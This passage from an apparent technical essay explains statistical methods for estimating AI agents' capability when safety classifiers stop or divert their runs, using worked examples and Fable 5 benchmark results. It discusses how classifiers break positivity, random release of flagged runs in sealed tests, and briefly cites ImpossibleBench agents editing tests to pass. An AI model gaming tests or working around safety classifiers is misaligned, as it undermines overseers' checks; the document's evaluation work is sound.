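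The method relies on three assumptions. First, there must be no unrecorded common cause: the record must include everything that influences both whether the classifier stops a run and whether the run would have succeeded. The data can't test this, because the evaluator can't see what the record leaves out. Second, every relevant kind of run must have some chance of finishing, a condition called positivity. Third, the stop model must be correct. If the classifier reacts only when a security task and early progress occur together, a model that treats the two as separate influences will produce the wrong weights.

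Many published analyses use stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with a second, simpler probability of remaining in the study to keep the weights from becoming extreme. An evaluator who wants one success rate at a fixed turn limit gains nothing by stabilising for time alone, because every run still under observation at a given turn gets the same adjustment. Stabilising can introduce bias when the analysis wrongly assumes a constant effect. In an example by Xuan and colleagues, the treatment works in the first month and has no effect in the second. Ordinary weights give the correct average hazard ratio of 0.646, while stabilised weights give 0.608, which exaggerates the benefit.

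### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 plain programming tasks and 100 security tasks, with one run on each. The classifier stops 10 plain runs, and the agent solves 45 of the other 90. The classifier also stops 80 security runs, and the agent solves 16 of the other 20.

Dropping the stopped runs gives 61 successes in 110 completed runs, or 55.5%. Plain tasks make up half the benchmark but 82% of the completed runs, so this figure mostly describes plain tasks. Weighting by task type corrects the imbalance. Each completed plain run gets a weight of 100/90, and each completed security run gets a weight of 100/20 = 5. This gives 50 + 80 = 130 weighted successes in 200, or 65.0%.

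Now suppose the log also shows which security runs had made early progress, such as finding a vulnerability, before any stop occurred.

| Kind of run | Runs | Stopped | Solved, of those finished | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 10 | 45 of 90 | 1.11 | 50 |
| Security, early progress | 60 | 55 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Security, no early progress | 40 | 25 | 11 of 15 | 2.67 | 29.3 |
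| Total | 200 | 90 | 61 of 110 | | 139.3 |

The estimate rises to 139.3 of 200, or 69.7%. The classifier stopped 92% of the runs with early progress and 63% of those without, and the runs with early progress were also more likely to succeed. Weighting by task type alone did not account for this. Adjusting for another recorded feature could change the estimate again, and Xuan and colleagues suggest adding variables one at a time to see how much it changes.

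The gain comes at a cost in precision. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

Effective sample size = (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*² = 200² / 937.8 ≈ 43.

The 110 completed runs therefore have an effective sample size of about 43, compared with about 65 when the weights account for task type alone. Most of the loss comes from the five completed security runs with early progress. They carry 60% of the weight on security tasks, 30% of all the weight, and 77% of the sum of squared weights in the denominator. If one of the five had failed, the estimate would have been 6 points lower.

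Five successes in five tries are compatible with a true success rate from 48% to 100%. If the rate for that group were 48%, the overall estimate would fall to 54%. Xuan and colleagues measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many samples drawn from the original data. That would be too optimistic here, because every sample drawn from five successes contains only successes.

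The problem is worse if the outcome never occurs among the completed runs. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the results of an attack test of Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's system card. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those answers led to a successful attack. A weighted estimate of how often attacks would succeed against Fable 5.1 alone is therefore zero, whatever the weights. If the classifier tended to divert the strongest attacks, the true rate could be well above zero.

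### Why classifiers break positivity

In medicine, the usual worry is that something affecting both the treatment and the outcome goes unrecorded. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and change the treatment without noting the frailty. This is less of a problem for an evaluator who has the transcript that the classifier read, because it records what the classifier saw when it stopped the run.

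The record of a stopped run can be missing more than the text of the interrupted turn. A probe reads the model's activations, including those from private reasoning that the API doesn't return in full. A plan that appears only in the unreturned reasoning could both trigger the probe and lead to a working attack.

Even a complete record creates a new problem if the classifier computes a score from the history and stops the run whenever the score reaches a threshold. Runs with identical histories then always get the same verdict, so the chance of a stop, given the full history, is either 0 or 1, and no completed run has a history that matches a stopped run's. Xuan and colleagues call this a structural violation of positivity, and a larger sample can't fix it. Their simulations include a version of it, in which a patient always leaves the assigned treatment once particular measurements reach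 a set level.

If an evaluator modelled such a classifier perfectly, every completed run would have a zero chance of being stopped at any turn. Every weight would then be 1, and the estimate in the worked example would return to 55.5%, the figure from dropping the stopped runs. A stop model that predicts stops almost perfectly is therefore a sign that few completed runs are comparable to the stopped ones.

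Practical violations are less serious. If each run of some kind has a 90% chance of being stopped, the classifier has a 12% chance of stopping all 20 runs in a small test, but more runs would eventually produce some completed ones. ProgramBench, where Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%, looks more like a structural violation.

### What randomness is left

The agent is one source of randomness, because a language model samples its words. Ten attempts at the same task produce ten different transcripts, and a classifier may stop six of them. But the agent's choices, such as when to start writing the attack, can affect both whether the classifier stops an attempt and whether the attempt would succeed. Comparing the six stopped attempts with the other four assumes that their differences don't matter for success.

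Randomness in the classifier's verdict on a fixed text would be much more useful. It could arise if small numerical differences between servers pushed a borderline score across the threshold, or if a developer tried a new classifier on only part of its traffic. *Fable 5回归24小时差评如潮！跑分大降，拒答问题，还偷偷骂用户* (克雷西, 2026), a Chinese article about complaints after Fable 5's return in July, reports that the model's safeguards blocked one user who asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", while another user got an answer to the same question. This is weak evidence of randomness, because the two conversations may have differed in ways the screenshots don't show.

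An evaluator can test whether a classifier's verdict is random by submitting the same saved conversation many times. If a classifier that screens the prompt flags it in 45 of 50 submissions, the evaluator can estimate the chance of a stop at that point as about 90% without a stop model. If the classifier flags all 50 or none, its verdict is probably fixed. The test is harder to interpret for classifiers that read the model's output, because each submission produces new output.

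Repeated submissions must also be independent of each other, so an evaluator should keep the fallback off and start a new conversation each time.

### The cost of coarser histories

In practice, an evaluator restores positivity by discarding information. The stop model uses a summary, such as the kind of task, the turn number and the last milestone reached, instead of the full transcript, so some runs with the same summary will have finished and others will not.

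The evaluator must then assume that whatever made the classifier treat runs with the same summary differently is unrelated to success. This is reasonable if one agent called its program an "exploit" and another called it a "test case", but not if one had started the attack while the other was still reading code. A more detailed summary makes this assumption more believable, but it makes positivity, the assumption that runs with any given summary have some chance of not being stopped, less believable.

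The most useful features are those that predict success, such as milestones, the number of failed attempts and whether the agent is repeating itself. The stop model should exclude features that trigger the classifier but are unrelated to success, such as alarming variable names, because they make the weights more extreme without removing any bias. An evaluator can look for such features by reading pairs of runs with the same summary but different classifier verdicts.

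*Estimating marginal survival function by adjusting for dependent censoring using many covariates* (Zeng, 2004) reduces a long list of patient characteristics to two scores, using one working model for survival and one for censoring. For agents, the evaluator would predict each run's chance of success and its chance of being stopped, then compare runs that were similar on both. If the classifier's stops were predictable, stopped and completed runs could differ so much on the second score that few comparable pairs remained.

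When some stopped runs have no comparable completed runs, the evaluator can put bounds on their successes and weight the rest. Suppose the classifier had stopped all 60 security runs with early progress. The other 140 runs would still contribute 79.3 weighted successes, and the 60 could contribute anything from 0 to 60. This combined method would put capability between 39.7% and 69.7%, while worst-case bounds on the same data would run from 28% to 75.5%.

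### Predicting the missing outcomes

An outcome model uses completed runs to predict success from a run's history, then applies those predictions to the stopped runs. In the worked example, it predicts success for 50% of the 10 stopped plain runs, all 55 stopped security runs with early progress, and 73% of the 25 without. Adding these to the 61 observed successes again gives 139.3.

The two methods agree here because both use the same three groups. They differ when the models have to smooth across many features. An outcome model may give more stable answers because it has no extreme weights, but it also hides failures of positivity. If the classifier always stops a certain kind of run, the model extrapolates from other kinds and still produces an estimate that looks precise. The evaluator should therefore check how many completed runs resemble each stopped one before trusting the model's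 predictions.

In multiple imputation, the evaluator uses an outcome model to draw each missing result at random as a success or a failure, and repeats this to create perhaps 50 completed data sets. The average of the 50 success rates is the estimate. The spread between them shows how much uncertainty the missing outcomes add to ordinary sampling error.

The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the success rates themselves. If the evaluator starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after five successes in five tries is 6/7, or 86%. Applying the same starting assumption to the other two groups as well lowers the overall estimate from 69.7% to 65.4%. Most of this drop comes from the assumption about the group with five completed runs.

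### Combining the two models

A doubly robust estimator uses both a stop model and an outcome model. Let *m* be a run's predicted chance of success, π its estimated chance of finishing without a stop, *R* equal 1 if it finished and 0 if the classifier stopped it, and *Y* its result. The estimate is the average over all runs of

*m* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *m*).

*R* is 0 for a stopped run, so only the prediction counts. For a completed run, the second part corrects the prediction by the observed error, scaled up to represent stopped runs of the same kind.

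Suppose the outcome model in the worked example ignores early progress and predicts 80% for every security run. Its predictions alone add up to 130 successes. The five completed runs with early progress each have a weight of 12 and did better than predicted, which adds 5 × 12 × 0.2 = 12. The 15 without it solved 11 tasks instead of the predicted 12, which subtracts 2.7 after weighting. The total is 139.3, so a correct stop model makes up for the error in the outcome model. If the outcome model includes early progress and the stop model doesn't, the predictions already add up to 139.3 and the corrections cancel out. If both models leave out early progress, the estimate stays at 130 successes, or 65.0%.

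The evaluator thus has two chances to model the recorded features correctly. Neither helps if an unrecorded factor affects both whether a run is stopped and whether it would have succeeded, or if some kind of run never finishes. These are the main problems when safety classifiers stop runs.

Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for measured factors and then show how the estimate changes if some dependence remains. In the worked example, the evaluator could assume that stopped runs would have succeeded less often than similar completed runs. If the difference were 20 percentage points in every group, the estimate would fall from 69.7% to 60.7%. It would drop below 50% only if the difference exceeded about 44 points. This is more informative than 69.7% alone because a security expert can judge whether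 a 44-point difference is plausible.

### Runs close to the threshold

A developer with access to the classifier's scores can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares runs just below the stopping threshold with runs just above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and runs scoring between 0.65 and 0.70 succeed half the time. Runs scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 are probably similar, so about half of them would have succeeded. If the fallback model finishes only 20% of them, stopping lowers the success rate on such runs by about 30 percentage points.

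The method suits a classifier that screens only the prompt, because each run then has one score. It works less well for long agent runs, where the score can change between turns. A run that scores 0.68 in turn 12 may reach 0.90 in turn 13, so many of the runs just below the threshold will also be stopped before they finish.

It also provides evidence only about borderline runs. A run that scores far above the threshold may come from an agent that has nearly completed an attack, and no unstopped runs have similar scores to compare it with. Outside evaluators usually can't use the method, because Anthropic's API gives the category of a refusal but not the classifier's score.

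### When the developer changes the classifier

If the classifier changes but the model's weights stay the same, an evaluator can run the same tasks before and after the change. The useful tasks are those that only one version of the classifier stops, because the agent can finish them under the other version and the evaluator can see the outcome.

Fable 5's return in July 2026 was such a change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the new cyber classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares June and July scores on two Mercor benchmarks.

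| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, observability (debugging from logs and other operating data) | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-Agents (professional services tasks) | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The APEX-SWE percentages are consistent with 300 trials in each category. If each category did have 300 independent trials, the drop in observability is about five standard errors, and the drop in integration is well within the range expected from chance.

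Mercor suggests that the re-released model struggles more with diagnosis than with construction. That describes the product a customer gets, but it is probably weak evidence about the underlying model, because Anthropic had warned that more debugging work would be flagged, and the score fell on the debugging tasks.

If nothing else changed and the new classifier stops everything the old one did, then

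Drop in score = *f* × (*u* − *v*),

where *f* is the share of runs that only the new classifier stops, *u* is Fable 5's success rate on those runs when it finishes them, and *v* is the success rate when Opus 4.8 takes over. Since *u* − *v* can't exceed 1, *f* must have been at least 19.3% for observability. If the new classifier stopped an extra half of the runs, the handover cost about 39 points on each. Mercor's post doesn't give the number of fallbacks, which would settle the matter.

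An evaluator who first tested Fable 5 in July would have had only the 50.33% score. In June, the model scored 69.67% with its earlier safeguards, which is a much better lower bound on what it can do without safeguards. An evaluator who didn't test in June can't get that score later, because the old classifier is no longer available after an update. It is therefore worth running a fixed set of tasks regularly, and again as soon as a developer announces a change.

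### Checking that the weights stayed the same

All of this depends on the weights being unchanged in July. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a new classifier and restored access to Fable 5, but doesn't say outright that the weights were the same. paddo does say so, and says a rerun by the benchmark company BridgeBench showed that a classifier was handing hard tasks to Opus 4.8. The handovers explain why scores fell, but they don't rule out a change in the weights as well.

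Mercor's APEX-Agents result is a negative control, a comparison that should show no change if the explanation is right. A generally weaker model should also have done worse on professional services tasks, but Fable 5 met an average of 59.2% of the grading criteria both times. Even if each of the 480 tasks had only one run, a general drop of more than about 7 points would be hard to reconcile with these scores. A smaller drop, or one confined to debugging, could still have gone undetected.

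The July runs used about 1.29 million tokens each, down from 1.37 million in June, although the number of tool steps hardly changed. This is slight evidence that the weights changed, but a change in Anthropic's serving software or in Mercor's setup could also explain it, as could a few handovers to Opus 4.8. On balance, unchanged weights are still the most likely explanation of the July results.

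An evaluator with better logs could check this more directly by comparing the agent's turns before the first flag. If the agent is unchanged, these turns should show the same mix of commands and the same distribution of answer lengths on the same tasks in both months. Comparing only the runs that finished without a flag would mislead, because the stricter July classifier leaves a different selection of runs. A partner with access to Mythos 5 could also rerun an old test, and a change in the scores would suggest that the shared weights had changed. The simplest step is to ask the developer for a version number that changes whenever the weights do.

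The August biology update is harder to use because diverted biology requests, which went to Opus 4.8 at launch, now go to Opus 5. Suppose the launch classifier diverted all of 100 biology questions to Opus 4.8, and after the update Fable 5 answers 60 of them and Opus 5 answers the other 40. A higher total score could come from Fable 5's answers or from the change of fallback model. The evaluator should score the 60 and the 40 separately, because only Fable 5's own answers are evidence of what it could have done on the questions that were stopped earlier.

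Those 60 would still be poor evidence about the rest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and the update mostly unblocked everyday health, educational and clinical questions. Molecular design and professional drug development stayed blocked. The reported 85% reduction in fallbacks covers all use of Anthropic's products, so the reduction on a benchmark of research tasks could be far smaller.

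Testing two configurations at the same time avoids the question of whether the weights changed between tests. paddo reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. With a standard error of about two points on each score, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 10.6 points. paddo calls the gap real, which is plausible given the known interventions, but its size is uncertain. The gap was also measured with a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced.

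### Letting chance decide which runs to stop

An evaluator with the developer's cooperation can create the missing randomness. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with other kinds of intervention in *Knowing When to Intervene*. In one of their tests, τ-bench Retail, an agent handles customer orders. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, the software recorded the history so far and randomly chose, with equal probability, either to have a second model review the call or to let it go ahead unreviewed. The run then continued, with a new random choice at the next call.

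Positivity holds in this design because each option always has a 50% chance of being chosen. Nothing unrecorded can influence the choice. The researchers also know the probabilities, so they don't need to model them. They used a doubly robust estimator for the average effect of one intervention, with later interventions still chosen at random. Even if the outcome model is poor, the estimate stays unbiased because the probabilities are known.

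The effect of an intervention may depend on when it comes. In ImpossibleBench, some coding tasks have contradictory tests, and the agent must not edit the tests to pass. Feedback that encouraged editing the tests raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth. The two confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that every classifier stop has the same effect.

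To apply this to safeguards, the evaluator would run the agent in a sealed test environment and, when the classifier flags a turn, randomly stop half of the flagged runs and let the other half continue. Sawarni and colleagues worked only with clearly defined moments such as tool calls. They suggest that future experiments use moments that software recognises by their meaning, such as when an agent proposes a harmful plan, which safety classifiers already detect.

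It is better to choose at random once, at the first flag, whether to stop a run, and to let a released run continue through all later flags. With a new random choice at every flag, a run would get past five flags only one time in 32, and ten flags one time in 1,024, so a few long runs would have very large weights. Sawarni and colleagues note the general problem that few randomised runs may follow a given policy, such as never intervening, over a long period.

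In the log-only example, the classifier flags 60 of the 100 invented runs, and the agent would have succeeded in 36 of those. Of the 40 unflagged runs, 10 succeed. If the evaluator releases 30 of the flagged runs, about 18 should succeed. Each released run has a weight of 2, so the estimate is (18 × 2 + 10) / 100 = 46%, the correct figure. The effective sample size is 62.5. Releasing only 6 flagged runs would still give the right answer on average, but the effective sample size would fall to about 16.

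A log-only classifier is better still when the developer permits it, because no outcome is missing. Random blocking is useful if staff must supervise every released run and can't watch all the flagged ones. It also lets evaluators estimate the safeguarded outcome from the same experiment, since the other flagged runs stop or go to the fallback model as they would in the product.

The evaluator can randomise the threshold instead. Suppose the software draws one threshold for each whole run, uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9. A run whose highest score is 0.8 finishes if its threshold is above 0.8, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gets a weight of 4. The chance of finishing depends only on the highest score, so the weights don't multiply from turn to turn. But runs that score above 0.9 always stop, and the evaluator can only put bounds on their results.

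One randomised data set can also help compare several blocking policies. In τ-bench Retail, Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the benefit of nine review policies, then tested each policy directly with 456 new runs. The confidence intervals from the two methods overlapped for all nine. A developer might use the same approach to compare blocking at the first sign of a vulnerability search with blocking only when an attack begins. Comparing policies this way requires more assumptions than estimating the effect of a single intervention, because researchers have to specify how the effect varies with the run's history. The agents in this study were fairly small models, so the approach still needs testing on frontier agents.

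Random release is suitable only for contained tests. If a developer let through 5% of flagged requests at random in a public product, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Containment also protects the estimate, because the method assumes that runs don't affect each other, and in AISI's July incident they did. If a released run left a working exploit where other agents could find it, unflagged runs might succeed by using it, so the evaluator needs to reset the environment after every run.

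## Comparing models and estimating time horizons when runs are stopped

Bounds and weights estimate one agent's ability at a time. A buyer or regulator often wants to know which of two agents is better. Stopped runs can distort both agents' scores in that comparison, and in different ways, because each agent's classifiers remove different runs.

Suppose two equally able agents, A and B, would each solve 80% of a benchmark's 50 easy tasks and 40% of its 50 hard ones. A's classifiers stop it on 40 of the hard tasks, and B's stop it on 40 of the easy ones. Each agent finishes 60 tasks, but A solves 44 of them (73%) and B solves 28 (47%). Each score is right for the tasks that agent finished, but the 27-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the two sets of tasks.

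### Tasks that both agents would finish

Frangakis and Rubin (2002) introduced the idea behind the principal stratum strategy in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. They sort patients into principal strata according to what would happen to each patient under each treatment. The treatment a patient gets can't change the patient's stratum, so any difference between treatments within a stratum is caused by the treatments.

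Given two agents, A and B, each task is one that both would finish, only A would finish, only B would finish, or neither would finish. An evaluator can compare what the two agents achieve by themselves, with their safeguards on, only on the tasks that both would finish.

Zhang and Rubin (2003) applied this idea to outcomes "truncated by death". For example, in a study of how a treatment affects quality of life after a year, a patient who dies in month 6 has no quality of life to measure. Zhang and Rubin's own example is a school programme's effect on final test scores, where students who drop out never get a score. They argue that these outcomes are neither censored nor missing, because a dropout has no hidden score that better records would reveal. The name is slightly confusing because ordinary truncation keeps a case out of the data, while a dropout stays in the data without a score.

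The estimand again determines whether a classifier stop resembles a death in this sense. Comparing models on the shared tasks is enough for a customer whose work is all permitted, but it doesn't show which model is more capable, because the stopped runs would have had outcomes if the classifiers had been off.

Evaluators can run both agents on every task and keep the tasks that both finish. Medical researchers usually can't observe which stratum a patient belongs to, because the patient gets only one of the treatments. Keeping the tasks that both agents finish works well if the classifiers react to the task itself. If the classifiers stop some attempts at a task and let others through, the evaluator can't identify the stratum from one run per agent and needs several attempts at each task.

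### Lee's trimming bounds

Readers of published scores often know only how many tasks each agent finished and how many it solved. The same is true in uplift trials, where each participant works with one model. Lee (2009) developed a method for this situation in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of the Job Corps, a large US government training programme.

Lee wanted to know whether the training raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages. If the training also helped people find work, the employed members of the trained group would include some who would otherwise have been unemployed, and their wages might be unusually low. Lee assumed monotonicity, which means that the training could affect employment in only one direction, for example by getting some people into work without putting anyone out of it. In that example, the trained group's workers are people who would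 have had jobs anyway plus a known share of extra ones. Removing that share from the bottom of the group's wage distribution gives an upper bound on the average wage of the people who would have worked anyway, and removing it from the top gives a lower bound. The bounds suggested that the programme raised wages.

Here is the same calculation for two invented agents on 100 tasks.

| | Finished | Solved | Solved, of those finished |
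|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| New agent | 80 | 56 | 70% |

We assume that the new agent's classifiers are stricter, so the old agent finished all 80 tasks that the new one finished. The new agent solved 70% of them. The old agent also finished 10 other tasks, but the totals don't show how many of those it solved. If it failed all 10, it solved 45 of the shared 80 (56%). If it solved all 10, it solved 35 of the shared 80 (44%). The new agent's lead on the shared tasks is therefore between 14 and 26 points.

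The width of Lee's bounds depends on the difference between the two stop rates. If both agents had finished 80 tasks, monotonicity would imply that they finished the same 80, so there would be nothing to trim. Worst-case bounds widen with every stop, and here they put the difference in unsafeguarded capability over all 100 tasks between 1 and 31 points.

Lee's method gets this precision by assuming monotonicity, which is more plausible for some pairs of agents than for others. The assumption is reasonable for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's automated attacker got far less past Fable 5's safeguards than past Opus 4.8's. It is doubtful for models from different companies, whose classifiers may cover different subjects. It can also fail for two agents behind the same classifier if the weaker one tries crude attacks that set the classifier off and the stronger one doesn't.

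Without the monotonicity assumption, the old and new agents might share as few as 70 tasks. The new agent's lead on those tasks could then be anywhere from 1 percentage point (46 solved against 45) to 44 percentage points (56 against 25).

### Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier for its scores on "untouched" tasks, is a useful real example because three agents attempted the same tasks. More than 250 industry experts supplied projects from their own work, such as parsing a company's financial filings or laying out a circuit board. Software checks most of the results. On the 152 public tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

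*Claude's Benchmark Problems* splits Fable 5's result by whether the fallback stepped in. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished itself. Where its safeguards handed the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If a share *d* of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, then

22.0 = 22.8 × (1 − *d*) + 17.6 × *d*,

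and *d* is about 15%. Rounding in the published scores could move it only between 13% and 17%. A share of 35% would give an overall score of 21.0%.

The 22.0% most likely comes from a different set of runs. On the untouched tasks, the article reports 22.8% for Fable 5 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. If both passed a whole number of tasks, then 101 of the 152 tasks must have been untouched, with Fable 5 passing 23 and GPT-5.5 passing 24. Opus 4.8's 15.8% also fits, at 16 of 101. That leaves 51 diverted tasks, and 9 of 51 is 17.6%. All four percentages therefore fit a split of 101 and 51, which makes the diverted share 34%, close to the reported 35%.

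These counts add up to 32 passes for Fable 5, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, which is possible only if Sun and colleagues averaged repeated runs. They did repeat some runs of Fable 5, and its score of 20.9% on one group of 55 tasks also corresponds to a fractional count, 11.5 passes. So probably the stop rate was about a third and the apparent 15% came from combining averages over different runs.

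The counts also allow a rough test of whether the diverted tasks were harder. Each model's total passes minus its passes on the untouched tasks gives its passes on the rest.

| | 101 untouched tasks | 51 diverted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 23 (22.8%) | 9 (17.6%), with Opus 4.8 taking over |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (23.8%) | about 12.5 (24.5%) |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 16 (15.8%) | about 8 (15.7%) |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, so the diverted tasks were probably no harder on average. The handover to a weaker model better explains Fable 5's lower score on them. The runs that were handed over did about as well as Opus 4.8 working alone.

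If Fable 5 had passed the diverted tasks at the same rate as the untouched ones, it would have scored 22.8% on the full set. It would have overtaken GPT-5.5 by passing 14 of the 51 diverted tasks (27%), only slightly above its rate on the rest. The results therefore don't show which model is more capable.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less sensitive to the stops. Fable 5 needed successes in only 2 of the 51 stopped runs to score higher. But if the fallback had been off and every stop had counted as a failure, Fable 5 would have scored 15.1%, just below Opus 4.8. This is a realistic possibility because the benchmark gives a zero to an agent that refuses and leaves no output.

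Other sources of error matter at least as much for such small gaps. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 7 points on the untouched tasks, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Scores also depend on the harness. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. When Sun and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 in five harnesses, its pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%. Opus 4.7's pass rate ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% across three harnesses and was lowest in Claude Code. A one-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could easily disappear or reverse in another harness.

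### Comparing a model with its own fallback

A fallback distorts one comparison in a predictable way. If Opus 4.8 finishes a share *f* of Fable 5's tasks and does as well on them as it would have alone, those tasks add nothing to the difference between the two models. The measured lead is

(1 − *f*) × Fable 5's lead on the tasks it finishes itself.

More stops therefore make Fable 5 look more like Opus 4.8, even if its own ability stays the same. The classifier change in July 2026 seems to have had this effect on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test. Fable 5's average over the two kinds of task fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Fable 5's weights had probably not changed, but someone who followed only this gap might have concluded that the model had lost half its advantage in a month.

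### Benchmarks that never enter the comparison

Truncation can also remove an entire benchmark. On ProgramBench, the classifiers routed every task to Opus 4.8, so there is no score for Fable 5 working alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private test questions.

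The reason ARC Prize's score is missing has nothing to do with how well Fable 5 would have done, so there are no grounds to expect that score to be especially high or low. ProgramBench is missing because of what its tasks involve. Classifiers tend to cover work at which the newest models are unusually strong, so leaving it out is more likely to hide a strength than a weakness.

In an invented example, two models take four tests, and safeguards block the first model on the cyber test, where it would have scored 90.

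| | Maths | Law | Coding | Cyber | Average of published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards | 80 | 70 | 60 | blocked | 70 |
| Model without | 78 | 72 | 63 | 67 | 70 |

The two models' published averages are equal. On the three tests both models took, the model without safeguards leads 71 to 70. If the other model took all four tests without its safeguards, it would lead 75 to 70. A ranking should at least use the same tests for every model, but that alone doesn't show which model is stronger at the work the ranking leaves out.

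A leaderboard can also omit a model entirely. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks 15 combinations of model and harness on a newer set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, nearly twice the best score from June, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 43.4%. No Fable model appears, and Snorkel AI gives no reason. On Snorkel AI's lists for other benchmarks, Fable 5.1 is between 1 and 5 points behind Opus 5.5 on three software engineering tests, but 23 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses researchers' own workflows (40.0% against 63.3%). Safeguards are a plausible cause of the larger gap, since LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 often refused biological work, but Opus 5.5 might also be better at science. Stop rates for each model would help to settle the question.

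### What truncation methods can recover

Statisticians have two main ways of correcting for truncation, and both rely on knowing how cases got into the data.

One method handles delayed entry, where observation starts late. If a patient joins a registry three months after diagnosis, researchers count that patient as at risk only from month 3 onward. They can't use the patient as evidence about the first three months, because anyone who died in that period could not have joined.

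Suppose an evaluator has complete logs of 100 agent runs and an archive of 200 others, but the archive kept only runs that were still going after turn 20. No classifier was active. In the complete logs, 10 runs succeed by turn 20, and 18 of the other 90 succeed by turn 40. In the archive, 40 of the 200 succeed between turns 21 and 40. Pooling everything gives 68 successes in 300 runs, or 23%. This is too low because the archive has lost its early successes. The correct calculation uses only the complete logs for the first 20 turns, where 90% of runs were still unfinished at the end. It uses both sources for the next 20, where 58 of 290 runs (20%) succeeded. The estimated success rate by turn 40 is

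1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

This works only if the evaluator knows when observation of each run began. Runs that enter late must also have the same prospects as runs already being observed at that point, and some runs must be observed from the start. If every log began at turn 20, the evaluator could estimate what happens after turn 20 but not how many runs ended before it.

The other method uses selection weights, which resemble the weights for stopped runs and count each observed case in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the data. Agents' Last Exam, for example, published only about a tenth of its 1,490 tasks, to keep the rest out of training data. The public set includes every task in the hardest tier, while the private pool has a larger share of easier ones. Opus 4.7 therefore did better when Sun and colleagues ran it on the full pool than it did on the public set. An evaluator with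 only the public tasks could correct most of this difference by giving each of the hardest tasks a weight of 1 and the easier ones larger weights, based on the known number of tasks in each tier.

Neither method can correct for a type of task that never enters the data. Its chance of selection is zero, so its weight would be 1 divided by 0, and no observed task can stand in for it. If Fable 5's classifiers block all work on rebuilding compiled programs, a thousand more programming tasks wouldn't show how well Fable 5 alone would do at it.

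An evaluator can still predict the missing score from other models' scores. If ten models took both ProgramBench and a general coding test, the evaluator can fit a line to their scores and use it to predict Fable 5's ProgramBench score from its general coding score. This assumes that Fable 5 follows the same pattern as the other models, which is least certain in the areas its classifiers cover.

A list of every planned test and task at least turns such omissions into known gaps, which the evaluator can put bounds on.

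### Time horizons

METR summarises an agent's ability as a length of time. It measures or estimates how long each task in its test suite takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The technology news site eWeek (2026) points out that such a horizon doesn't mean the agent can run for eight hours.

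The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, the agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If λ is the failure rate per hour, the success rate on a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and

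Horizon = ln 2 / λ.

Now add a classifier that stops runs at a constant rate of μ per hour of task length. If the evaluator counts each stop as a failure, the two rates add up:

Measured horizon = ln 2 / (λ + μ).

A stop rate of 0.173 an hour would by itself stop half of all four-hour runs. At that rate, an agent with a true horizon of 4 hours has a measured horizon of 2.0 hours, and one with a true horizon of 8 hours has a measured horizon of 2.7 hours, so doubling the true horizon raises the measured one by only a third. A true horizon of 16 hours would give a measured horizon of 3.2 hours, and no agent could have a measured horizon above 4 hours. A forecaster who plotted these results would see progress levelling off even if the true horizon kept doubling.

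Other ways of counting stops give very different horizons. The table assumes that a run ends as soon as the agent makes a fatal mistake.

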